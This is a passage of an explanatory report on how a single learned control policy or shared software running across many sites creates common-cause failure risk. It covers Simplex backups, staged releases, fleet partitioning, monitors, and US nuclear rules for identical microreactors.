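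NUREG/CR-7007 also ranks three broad strategies for combining these differences. The first uses fundamentally different technologies, such as analogue and digital. The second uses different approaches within one technology, and the third uses different versions of one approach, such as two makes of microprocessor. A fleet using neural networks from two companies would usually be closest to the third strategy, while one that paired a learned policy with hand-written rules would be nearer to the first.

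### When one model is the better choice

For many fleets, one well-tested model is safer than four. Four models need four sets of engineers, tests and security fixes, so the same budget buys less testing for each. Operators who move between sites have to learn how each model behaves, which creates new chances for human error. Voting among models at one site also adds voting software, which can itself fail.

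Standardisation makes faults easier to trace as well. France's identical reactors had cracks in the same pipes, but because the reactors were alike, EDF knew where to look next. If four policies each ran a quarter of the fleet, a failure at one site would be a useful warning for only that quarter.

Whether running different models is safer than running one depends on how much less reliable each model becomes and how many faults they still share. In the 100-site example, if each of four models is two and a half times as likely to fail as a single standard model, and 40 percent of their faults affect all four, the yearly chance of losing every site is 2.5 percent × 0.4, or 1 percent. This is the same as the risk with one model, and the operator would also have many more partial outages. If only 5 percent of the faults were shared, the chance of losing every site would fall to about 1 in 800.

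Suppliers can recover some of the lost experience by sharing descriptions of failures. If one policy mishandles a 42°C day, the other three teams can add such a day to their tests without training on the same records. The policies would then have less data in common than if all the sites pooled their records, but every team would still depend on the description being accurate.

Two quite different controllers may be better value than four similar ones. Each would gather half of the fleet's experience, and the operator could spend the savings on testing. The second controller should use different data and a different method, and have done well in conditions where the first one failed. If no such controller is available, the money is probably better spent on testing the first one, spare capacity or a good fallback.

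## Isolating sites from one another and from the AI controller

An operator that runs one policy at every site can still limit the harm a mistake does at each site and the number of sites it reaches. The evidence for these defences is uneven. Google and Trane have described limits on learned policies in real cooling plants, but the tests of automatic takeover and failure detection used a pendulum, a simulated power network and robot arms. The methods for dividing a fleet come from cloud computing, where they protect conventional software.

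### Limits on what the policy may do

The simplest limit is a permitted range for each setting. Luo and colleagues report that at one of the two sites where Trane tested learned cooling control, the policy could set the chilled water temperature only between 40 and 52°F. A hand-written rule determined how many chillers ran. Each chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, and the neural networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

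Ranges block absurd commands whatever their cause, including bad training, a faulty update or a cloud reply meant for another site, but they don't block a wrong command inside the range. In the heatwave example, three chillers is a permitted number but one too few. Catching that mistake requires a limit on the result, such as the temperature at the servers. Trane's system had such limits too. If conditions violated one by more than a set tolerance, the building went back to its ordinary rules, and a person had to flip a switch before the AI could take over again.

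Writing good limits is hard. The facility managers had never needed to state theirs so exactly, and some combinations of limits left the policy with no permitted action. Others were so tight that Trane's own rules violated them too. A supplier that used the same list of limits at every site would leave the same gaps at all of them.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards for Google's data centres. Before sending a command, the system discards low-confidence actions. The cloud service and the local controls then each check the command against their own limits. The system monitors continuously for broken limits, and the cloud and the site stay in constant contact. If the AI breaks a limit, the site switches automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough that the equipment doesn't suddenly change speed. The site's ordinary rules are a backup, and operators can override the AI at any time.

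Google also kept the AI within a narrower range of conditions than it could have. This gave up some savings, but the system still cut energy use by about 30 percent on average. Gamble and Gao don't report how often any safeguard was needed or whether it worked.

The double check is probably the most useful of the eight safeguards against a shared fault, provided that local engineers write their own limits. A limit missing from the cloud's list could then still be on the site's. The confidence estimate is weaker protection because, in the Trane trials, it came from ten networks with the same design and training data, differing only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. If that data included no 42°C days, all ten could still recommend three chillers on such a day, whether or not that was right.

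### An independent safety system

A safety instrumented system gives stronger protection because it works even if the policy, the cloud and the ordinary controls have all failed. But it protects the plant by shutting it down. If a shared policy pushes 100 furnaces towards a dangerous temperature on the same day and every safety system works, the furnaces are undamaged but the company loses production from all of them at once.

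A shared fault also means that every site needs its safety system at the same time. Suppose each safety system has a 1 percent chance of failing when needed. With 100 sites, the chance that at least one fails is 63 percent. The average number of safety system failures would be the same if the policy went wrong at each site on a different day, but engineers could then withdraw the policy after the first few shutdowns.

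The safety system is not fully independent of the policy if both use the same thermometer, because a reading that is too low will cause errors in both. It also loses independence if an engineer lets the policy adjust the shutdown limit to avoid unnecessary stops.

### The Simplex design

A plant can also switch to a simpler controller before it has to shut down. The Simplex design does this for complex controllers that nobody can fully verify. Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two programs that sort a list. One is fast but may contain mistakes, and the other is slow but proven correct. A simple checker tests whether the fast program has only rearranged the items and whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final answer is always right even if the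 fast program fails.

Checking a control command is harder because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. A Simplex monitor therefore tests whether the simple controller could still recover the plant after the command. If so, the monitor allows the command, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its main flight-control software is complex and was written for that aircraft. The backup uses control rules from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for more than 25 years. The main software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the conditions that the backup can handle.

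The backup only has to keep the plant safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that it doesn't have to perform as well as the learned controller. In a data centre, the backup could run every chiller at full power, which wastes energy but protects the servers.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the design on a real pendulum that a motor keeps balanced upright. A neural network did the balancing. Every two milliseconds, a monitor calculated an instability index,

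xᵀPx,

where x lists the pendulum's angles and speeds, and the matrix P describes which states the backup can recover from. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and handed control back only when it fell below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds stops the controllers from switching back and forth. When the team gave the pendulum a hard push, the network made it less stable, and the backup took over and steadied it.

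A second test used a learned controller for solar power in a simulated microgrid. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) first replaced that controller with a faulty one that kept raising the voltage. In 100 runs, the backup took control an average of about nine milliseconds before the voltage would have passed its limit. In ordinary runs, the learned controller never triggered the switch. It also brought the voltage to its target in about 30 percent less time than the backup, so the plant can keep most of the benefit of the learned controller.

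### What a Simplex backup leaves exposed

Both experiments relied on a good model of the equipment, which is harder to get for a whole cooling plant. Suppose the servers in the heatwave example must stay below 32°C. The monitor checks the temperature every five minutes, and a fourth chiller takes ten minutes to start, so the extra cooling can arrive up to 15 minutes after the room crosses the threshold for switching to the backup. If the room warms by 0.2°C a minute with three chillers running, it can warm by 3°C in that time, so the threshold must be set at 29°C.

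If hot exhaust on the roof doubles the rate to 0.4°C a minute, the room can gain 6°C and reach 35°C. Every site with that threshold and a crowded roof could overheat, even though each has a backup. A threshold of 26°C would be safe at both rates but would also take control from the policy on many harmless days.

Broken equipment can cause a similar problem by changing how a plant behaves. A backup controller designed for the healthy plant may then no longer work, as Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex*. They propose a more robust design that handles software and physical failures together.

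The switching rule is therefore the critical part of the design. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) compares Simplex with some alternatives. Filters that correct each command can make the output jump back and forth, blends of two controllers are hard to certify, and predicting every state the plant could reach takes a lot of computing power. The computing demand matters much less for a cooling system that acts every five minutes than for a pendulum.

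Simplex protects against a bad policy whether the fault came from training, an update or an attacker. It does not protect against bad sensors if both controllers use them, as they did on the pendulum. It also does not remove the risk from identical software, since every site may run the same monitor and backup. *GURU* (2026) cites operating experience from nuclear plants in which faults common to every identical copy were the main common-cause concern in digital controls. Simple software is easier to verify, so the backup is less likely than the policy to have such a fault, but any fault it did have would be present at every site.

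The policy also has to be unable to interfere with the backup. Nesti and colleagues ran a neural network and its backup on one chip but in separate virtual machines, and only the backup's virtual machine could operate the motor. The backup also took over if the neural network's output came late. In a fleet that runs its policy in the cloud, the monitor and the backup need to be on site, or an outage would disable them along with the policy.

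### How much a staged release can reveal

In a staged release, the operator installs a new version at a few sites and extends it to the rest only if they run well. This works best for faults that appear quickly. Suppose a fault shows up at each site at an average rate of λ per day, independently of the other sites. The chance that k sites run for T days without seeing it is exp(−kλT), so the chance that the trial reveals it is

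1 − exp(−kλT).

The product kT is the number of site-days. For a fault that appears once per 1,000 site-days, the formula gives these results.

| Trial | Site-days | Chance of revealing the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 sites for 14 days | 70 | 7% |
| 5 sites for 90 days | 450 | 36% |
| 20 sites for 30 days | 600 | 45% |
| 20 sites for 115 days | 2,300 | 90% |

If a fault appeared about every ten days in a fleet of 100 sites, five sites would have to run for about 15 months to have a 90 percent chance of showing it at least once.

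A trial without failures is weak evidence that the failure rate is low. If 70 site-days pass without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one failure per 23 site-days (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). At that rate, a fleet of 100 sites would average more than four failures a day.

The formula also assumes that staff notice the fault every time it appears. If they miss half of its appearances, the trial has to be twice as long. The formula treats five sites as five independent chances to see the fault, which is wrong if the sites share weather, so an operator should spread the trial across climates.

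The trials at Trane's two sites lasted three months each, but the policy ran only on alternate days so that Luo and colleagues could compare it with the ordinary rules. It therefore ran for about 90 site-days in total, which gives a 9 percent chance of revealing a fault that appears once per 1,000 site-days.

Daily retraining also meant that no set of weights ran for long. A trial like this can test the training method and the code around it, but not next month's weights, which don't exist yet. The team therefore tested each new model before using it. For example, they changed the chilled-water setting by half a degree in the model's input and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected. These tests revealed that earlier models had made accurate predictions while ignoring the settings altogether. Such tests are easy to repeat for every site and version.

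### Why a summer trial misses a winter fault

Some chiller plants have a cold-weather mode, called free cooling, in which outside air cools the water and the compressors stay off. At one of the Trane sites, two of the policy's 12 settings applied only in this mode, so a trial in July would never use them.

Suppose a fault appears once per 50 site-days during free cooling, which runs for 100 days a year, and never at other times. Averaged over the year, the fault appears about once per 180 site-days. Putting that average into the formula gives five sites running for 90 days a 92 percent chance of revealing the fault. If the 90 days fall in summer, the true chance is zero. In winter, the fault would appear about twice a day across a fleet of 100 sites.

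When the rate changes over time, the engineer has to add up the rate for each day of the trial instead of multiplying an average rate by the trial's length. Fourteen days in January at the same five sites would have a 75 percent chance of revealing the fault, far higher than the chance over a whole summer. Luo and colleagues ran their trials between the warm and cold seasons to cover a wider range of weather. An operator with sites in both hemispheres could test summer and winter at the same time.

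Software companies can move much faster. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* reports that Amazon typically waits at least one hour after the first small stage, 12 hours after the first region and two to four hours after each later one. A web service that handles 1,000 requests a second has 3.6 million chances to fail in one hour. A cooling policy that acts every five minutes makes only about 20,000 decisions in 70 site-days, most of them in similar weather.

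Amazon's teams can also require a minimum number of requests before a release continues, such as 100 calls to a certain function. A plant operator could similarly require a minimum number of hours in each operating mode, such as 100 hours of free cooling and 100 hours above 35°C. The release would take longer, but two weeks of mild weather would not count as a full test. Some conditions are too dangerous to wait for or create on purpose. Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) report in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* that thorough tests on physical systems can be too expensive or even technically impossible. For those conditions, the operator has to rely on simulation and the backup.

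### Dividing the fleet into groups

Cloud companies limit the spread of a failure by dividing a service into cells. *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2023), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes each cell as a complete copy of the service that handles its own share of the customers and exchanges no data with the others. In its example of a service with ten cells, the failure of one leaves 90 percent of requests unaffected. Amazon's teams have used this method for more than a decade.

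The operator of 100 plants could similarly form ten groups of ten sites. Each kind of separation limits a different cause.

| What each group has of its own | What it keeps within one group | What can still reach every group |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | The loss of a server or network link | A fault in software that all the servers run |
| Logins and passwords | A stolen login | A security flaw in equipment that every group uses |
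| Update dates | An update that fails within days | A defect that appears months later |

None of these separations changes the policy, so a heatwave that reaches all ten groups can still expose the same mistake everywhere.

Separate hosting can still help a lot. In the earlier example, one cloud service left all 100 sites without their policy for about nine hours a year. With ten separate services of the same quality, each site is still without its policy for about nine hours a year. But if 5 percent of that downtime comes from software that all ten services share, the whole fleet loses its policy at once for only about 26 minutes a year.

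Update dates work in a similar way. If the operator updates one group a week and a fault appears three weeks after installation, three or four groups will have the bad version by then. A defect that stays hidden for months, like the one behind Microsoft's November outage, would reach all ten groups. Longer gaps between updates let the operator catch more faults, but some groups wait longer for improvements.

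The choice of sites in each group matters too. Suppose the fleet has ten sites in each of ten regions. If every group is one region, a bad update can stop all the sites in that region. If each group has one site from every region, the update stops only one site per region, and the other nine there can take over its work. AWS's *Implement change* describes the same principle in AWS's rule against changing more than one availability zone (a separate cluster of data centres) in a region at the same time.

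Some parts of a system are hard to divide. A cell-based service needs a router to send each request to the right cell, and AWS recommends keeping the router as simple as possible because it is a single point of failure for all the cells. A plant fleet may not need a router, since each site can have a fixed connection to its group's server. But the fleet probably has one system for installing updates and creating accounts, and whoever controls that system can reach every group.

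Smaller groups limit the damage further but cost more to run. If each of 100 sites is its own group, a server failure affects only one site, but the company has to maintain 100 servers and protect 100 sets of passwords. Tired staff may start to reuse passwords, and one stolen password could then give access to several groups.

Companies usually also put firewalls between their office computers and their plant controls. Crichton and colleagues warn that an AI system that uses both networks gives attackers more ways in. A cooling policy that reads server workloads to anticipate heat might need a connection between the two. A connection that only carries data towards the policy would be safer than a two-way one.

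### Monitors with the same blind spot

Most of these defences depend on noticing a failure early. Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, built a monitor for robot arms that learned tasks from human demonstrations. While a robot works, the monitor compares the robot's progress with the demonstrations and raises an alarm if it differs too much from all of them. On four real tasks, including folding a towel and hanging up a mug, the monitor was nearly 95 percent accurate, measured as the average of the share of failed attempts that triggered an alarm and the share of successful attempts that didn't.

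A monitor that catches 95 percent of bad days and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of good ones would not be accurate enough for a plant where failures are rare. If the policy fails on one site-day in 1,000, the monitor would raise about 50 false alarms for every real one. A fleet of 100 sites would have about five false alarms a day. If each one triggered a switch to the backup, the monitor would cause far more interruptions than the policy. If staff reviewed each one instead, they would probably soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

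The remaining 5 percent of bad days are a bigger concern for a fleet. If each site's monitor misses a fault independently, the chance that all 100 miss it is practically zero, and the first few alarms would warn everyone. But if the misses come from a blind spot that every copy shares, that chance is 5 percent.

The robot monitor might well have such a blind spot, because it uses the policy's internal representation of the camera images. If the policy can't distinguish a dangerous scene from a normal one, the monitor may not be able to either. A monitor with its own sensors and a different method would be safer, for the same reasons that apply to a second controller.

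*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) combines a monitor for inconsistent behaviour with one that checks whether the robot is making progress on its task. In the heatwave example, the first monitor would miss a policy that runs three chillers all afternoon, because its behaviour is consistent. Only a check on the room temperature would reveal the mistake.

Even that check depends on an accurate thermometer. At one Trane site, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the water supply. The policy learned to compensate and requested 47°F to get water at the 45°F upper limit. If a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same command would produce water that was 2°F too warm until the policy adapted. The main sensor would show this, and the site could switch to its ordinary rules. But if a company recalibrated these sensors at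 every site in the same week, the error could occur everywhere at once. And if the main sensor had been the wrong one, the water would have been too warm all along, and neither the policy nor the monitor would have detected it.

### When every site falls back together

A site with a working fallback controller loses only efficiency when it loses the policy, but sites that share a policy will often need their fallbacks at the same time.

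Suppose cooling uses 9 megawatts at each site under the AI policy and 10 under the ordinary rules. If 100 sites switch to the ordinary rules at once, demand on the grid rises by 100 megawatts. Random delays would spread out the increase after a harmless cloud outage, but a site that is already overheating can't safely delay the switch.

A fallback that seldom runs can also break without anyone noticing. If hidden faults develop at 5 percent of sites a year and staff test the fallbacks once a year, an average of 2.5 percent will be broken at any time. If 100 sites needed their fallbacks at once, two or three would have no working fallback. Monthly tests would cut the average to about 0.2 percent. Changes shared by all sites are more dangerous than these scattered faults. For example, a new sensor data format could disable the old fallback rules at every site while the AI policy kept working.

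The Trane trials happened to avoid this problem. Because control alternated daily, the ordinary rules ran every other day, and any fault in them would have shown up quickly. A fleet could instead put one of its 100 sites on the fallback each day. Each site would then test its fallback about once every 100 days, and the company would give up only 1 percent of its energy savings. The test days should include some hot ones, because rules that work in April may still run too few chillers at 42°C.

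Regular days on the fallback would also keep operators in practice. An engineer who has watched the AI run a plant for three years may be slow to take over, and in a shared failure every site would have this problem on the same day. The support team would also be busiest then, as Waymo's remote staff were in the San Francisco power cut. Slow takeover is a plausible risk, but neither Google nor Trane has published measurements of it, and the Trane trials were too short to show it.

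### Rolling back to an earlier version

If a new version causes trouble, the operator can return to the previous one. AWS's *Cell deployment* recommends doing this at any sign of failure, while only a few cells have the new version. The operator can also install new software with its new features switched off, then turn them on group by group. Turning a feature off is quicker than reinstalling the old version. However, the system that controls these switches connects every group, so one wrong instruction could turn on a faulty feature everywhere.

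Rolling back to an earlier version of the policy corrects a fault only if that version doesn't share it. If no version was trained on data from a 42°C day, last month's weights will make the same mistake of running three chillers. The earlier version must also be compatible with the plant's current equipment. If a site has replaced its sensors since that version was in use, the policy may process their readings incorrectly.

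A policy that keeps learning can relearn a mistake after a rollback. Suppose a sensor fault corrupts a week of records and the retrained policy starts to overcool the building. Restoring last week's weights fixes the problem only until the next round of training, which uses the same bad records. The operator also has to remove those records at every site whose model learned from them, and can do so only if the company has logged which data went into each version.

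## How nuclear regulators treat common causes in reactor fleets

The owner of a chiller plant can decide whether to pay for a fallback controller, but a reactor owner has to convince a regulator that a shared software fault would not endanger the public. US policy on such faults dates from 1993, covers conventional software and treats each plant separately. In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to license identical small reactors in bulk, which has raised the question of whether it should assess accidents at several reactors together.

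### US policy on shared software faults

In 1993, the NRC's commissioners adopted a four-point policy on software faults that could disable every redundant division of a reactor's protection system at once.

Applicants had to check their designs for vulnerability to shared failures. For each accident in the plant's safety analysis, they had to show that the plant could cope if a shared failure occurred during the accident. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needed a different system, unlikely to have the same fault, that could do the same job or protect the plant in another way. The control room also needed displays and manual controls that did not depend on the protection computers.

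The commissioners thought such failures were unlikely, so they relaxed the rules. Applicants could use realistic assumptions instead of deliberately pessimistic ones, and the backup could be ordinary equipment if its quality was good enough. But the policy applied regardless of how much risk the fault added, so an owner might have to install a backup that made little difference to safety.

In May 2023, the commissioners approved a second route. An applicant can still analyse every accident, but can also use the plant's risk assessment or combine the two. For each shared failure, the applicant must now show that the design reasonably prevents it, that the plant can cope with it, or that it adds little risk. The higher the risk, the more rigorously the applicant must justify measures other than diversity, such as extra testing. A diverse backup is still compulsory if the risk is significant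 and no other measure is adequate. The independent manual controls are also still compulsory, unless the applicant proposes an equally safe alternative.

Suppose a plant's protection software always fails when needed, a separate shutdown system fails once in 10,000 demands, and the core is damaged if both fail. If the plant needs protection once in 1,000 years, the software fault adds about 0.1 in a million per year to the frequency of core damage. US guidance generally treats an increase of less than one in a million per year as very small, so the applicant could argue against a further backup. If the plant needs protection once in ten years, the increase is ten in a million per year, and that argument fails.

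An applicant could use this route for a learned policy by assuming that the policy fails. Showing that the design prevents the failure is much harder. US guidance has accepted exhaustive testing for very simple devices, but a policy that reads 50 measurements, each with ten possible values, has 10⁵⁰ input combinations, too many to test.

The assessment covers one facility, so it doesn't account for how many others run the same program. A hundred reactors could each pass with a risk of one in 10 million per year, even if one fault would put all of them in danger in the same week. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the NRC has proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules, so its policy may change again.

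### Joint advice on AI from three regulators

The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published their shared views on AI in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They describe the paper as neither requirements nor guidance, and any binding rules would have to go through each agency's usual process. If one of the three accepts a use of AI, the others can still reject it.

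The paper sorts uses of AI into four categories, which it calls regions, by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the AI acts.

| | AI advises, and people can check its output first | AI acts with little or no human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure has little or no effect on safety or security | Region one | Region two |
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region three, such as help with designing or maintaining safety systems | Region four, such as AI-optimised control and protection |

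A learned policy that adjusted a reactor's power every few seconds would probably belong in region four, because nobody could check each command in time. In that region, either the AI has to work properly or more robust equipment has to prevent the harm when it doesn't.

In their discussion of region three, where people still check the output, the regulators warn that AI systems used across "multiple reactor facilities" could suffer common-cause failures, as existing safety systems can. Suppose ten reactors use one AI tool to decide how often to inspect their valves, and it recommends intervals twice as long as they should be. Engineers at all ten sites might approve the recommendation because it looks reasonable. The valves would then deteriorate over months or years, as in many of the hardware fleet events described earlier, so there would be some time to notice the problem.

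Even a use of AI that appears harmless can affect safety indirectly. In the regulators' example, an AI system analyzes a plant's turbine maintenance records and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can force the reactor to shut down, which puts unnecessary demands on its safety systems. If a whole fleet followed the same advice, every site would have more shutdowns.

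The regulators recommend the simplest technology that can do the job, because engineers can more easily work out how it might fail. Where AI is worth using, they suggest pairing it with simple equipment that stops unknown failures from causing harm, much as the Simplex design does. They add that some failures would be so serious that an owner would find it very hard to justify using AI at all.

The regulators also expect diversity, redundancy and separation to remain useful for ensuring that safety never depends entirely on one element. Existing nuclear standards were written before AI was a concern, so the regulators suggest that owners identify which parts still apply and find other protection for whatever the standards don't cover.

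The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a standard the process industries also use, recommends against using AI to correct faults in safety software at the three highest of its four safety levels.

### Licensing identical reactors in bulk

Microreactors produce between a few kilowatts and several tens of megawatts. Several companies want to build them in factories and ship them to mines, military bases and remote towns. In May 2025, the US president ordered the NRC to create a process for licensing such reactors in high volume. The NRC's proposal, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), would add Part 57 to US nuclear regulations.

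The order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule, and the NRC appears to have missed it. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that the NRC published two notices in the Federal Register that day, both on other subjects. The provisions described here come from the May proposal and may differ in the final rule.

A reactor would have to meet two main tests to qualify. In a serious accident, nobody outside the site could receive a dose of more than 1 rem, about three years of natural background radiation. The reactor could not contain more than 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium, compared with about 70 to 150 in today's large reactors. Its design would also need features such as cooling that works without pumps after a shutdown, and physics that reduces power as the temperature rises.

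Under the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, one application could cover any number of reactors of essentially the same design. The applicant could name specific sites or a large area, which may include population centres. The NRC expects to issue an operating licence within six to 12 months of accepting an application. Once it has approved a reactor for an area, it could allow a simple installation to run within days of the company choosing a site.

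An applicant could also ask for "generic finality", meaning that questions settled for the first reactor stay settled in later applications for the same design. This could reduce shared faults if the NRC and the public put more effort into the first review. But if that review misses a mistake in the control software, later reviews would not normally cover that software again. The proposal lets people who live far from the first reactor challenge the generic parts of its design, because the decision could later affect a reactor near them.

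Design changes would also spread more easily. If the NRC approved a change to a factory-built design, owners could, under certain conditions, make it without applying separately. That would help correct a shared fault quickly, but it could also spread a bad change to many reactors. The proposal allows owners to make the change but doesn't require them all to do so on the same day, so they could still introduce it in stages.

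Companies could also run standard operating programmes for a whole fleet from their headquarters. The NRC expects to rely on targeted inspections of these reactors rather than full-time inspectors, so none of its staff would be on site every day to notice a fault.

The attorneys general of New Mexico, California, seven other states and the District of Columbia oppose much of this in *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026). They object that applicants could choose their own definitions, design standards and quality programmes for largely untested reactors. They also argue that generic finality would protect designs from later challenges without the rigour the NRC applies to other generic decisions.

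### Remote operation and shared operators

Part 57 would let companies monitor or control a reactor from outside its site. It would also allow autonomous operation, but the proposed definition is narrow. The reactor would have to perform its operating and safety functions without relying on a person, an outside command or input from an active control system. This definition suits a reactor that stays stable through its own physics more than one run by a learned policy, since the policy would itself be an active control system.

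Current US rules specify how many licensed operators a plant needs. Under Part 57, the company would instead propose its own staffing plan, backed by studies of how people work with the controls, and the NRC would have to approve it. In blog posts, Devanney (*Part 57*) points out that a site could in theory have no staff, and genathekernel (*NRC Part 57*) adds that one licensed operator could in theory run a whole fleet remotely.

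*Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026) describes a rule under which a company could train and examine its own operators, and send the NRC a list of them each year, if no operator action is needed to keep the dose below 1 rem. Otherwise, the NRC would license each operator individually and require a medical examination. In both cases, the operator would need to be able to shut the reactor down immediately.

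A shared operator could be overwhelmed as Waymo's remote staff were. Suppose one operator is always on duty for 20 reactors, and each reactor needs half an hour of attention every ten days, so the operator averages one hour of work a day. If a faulty update sets off the same alarm at all 20 at once, the last reactor waits nine and a half hours for attention. The wait should not cause a radiation hazard if the reactors are safe without an operator, but it could leave a remote town without power. The NRC could ask applicants to show how they would handle the same alarm at every reactor.

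The proposal would also let reactors change their output automatically in response to outside signals, as long as automatic controls, protective features or an operator keep them safe. If every reactor in a fleet followed the same wrong signal, each could stay within its own safety limits while the grid lost a large amount of power, as it did when California's solar inverters stopped together.

### The dispute over accidents at several reactors

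A plant that qualifies under Part 57 may contain several reactors, and it is not entirely clear whether the proposed 1 rem dose limit covers an accident at one of them or at all of them. The proposed section 57.25, which Devanney quotes, applies the limit to a "nuclear reactor or nuclear plant design". The same section applies its fuel limit to each individual reactor, and this difference in wording suggests that the dose limit may cover the whole plant.

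The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes new nuclear energy, wants the NRC to delete "nuclear plant design" from that section. In its *Public Comment on Part 57 Rulemaking* (2026), it also objects to draft guidance that applicants should consider accidents at several units even if the units are independent, which it calls unprecedented. The older siting rules in Part 100 require such an analysis only if reactors are so interconnected that an accident at one "could affect the safe operation of any other".

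More recent rules give the alliance less support. In March 2026 the NRC approved Part 53, a separate set of rules for advanced reactors. Under Part 53, the NRC expects risk assessments to cover "multi-module effects", according to Campbell (2026) in *Navigating Nuclear*. But Part 53 also covers large and complex reactors, so the NRC could reasonably ask for less from small ones.

Other parts of the proposal deal with physical links between reactors. An applicant with several reactors on one site would have to limit their number and arrangement, assess whether work at one could endanger another, and describe any equipment they share. A single server that controlled four reactors would presumably count as shared equipment, but four copies of one program on separate computers might not.

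The attorneys general object that owners could cover several reactors with one level of financial assurance. This works best if accidents are independent. If a shared fault damages four reactors and the money is only enough for one accident, most of the cost has to come from elsewhere.

### When identical software is the only link

Suppose a site has four reactors that share no pipes, cables or staff but run the same control software. Each reactor's worst accident would give a person at the site boundary a dose of 0.4 rem. Each reactor passes the 1 rem limit when assessed separately, but the four together could give that person 1.6 rem, so the plant fails the limit when they are assessed together.

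There are good arguments for the alliance's position. An accident at one reactor would not affect the others, so the combined dose requires four separate accidents. If each reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident per year and they are independent, the chance that two or more of the four have one in the same year is about 1 in 1.7 billion. The software link would be just as strong if the reactors were 100 miles apart, so a rule that counted only neighbouring reactors would encourage companies to spread them out without making the software any safer. It may be better to look for the software fault when the NRC approves the design, because that review covers every copy.

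The best argument for assessing the reactors together is that the Part 100 test covers only cascading failures, whereas a shared software fault would be a common cause. If such a fault causes a tenth of each reactor's accidents, the chance of four accidents together is 1 in a million per year, about 1,700 times the chance of two happening together by coincidence. The person at the boundary would receive the combined dose from all four.

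Which side is right depends on what the software can do. If the reactor's physical features prevent a release whatever commands the software sends, a software fault can't cause the four accidents, and there is little reason to add up the doses. If the software could withdraw the control rods and block a shutdown, the NRC should assess the reactors together. It could require applicants either to show that no command from the shared software can cause a release, or to assess all the reactors on the site together. This would be close to its 2023 policy on software within one plant.

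Part 57 would let some applicants calculate the dose from a "maximum hypothetical accident", a severe release assumed regardless of how likely it is or whether a credible chain of events leads to it. This makes the calculation simple and cautious for one reactor, but it doesn't show whether a software fault could cause the same release at another. Applicants who use this method would need an extra analysis to show that.

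Adding up the doses at one site would still not account for the rest of the fleet. A hundred sites with one reactor each could all pass the dose test even if one software fault would shut down every reactor on the same day. The NRC's main concern is radiation, so the loss of electricity would be mostly a problem for the customers. A mine or remote town with no grid connection would need another source of power, such as diesel generators, because the same fault could also shut down a second reactor with the same software.
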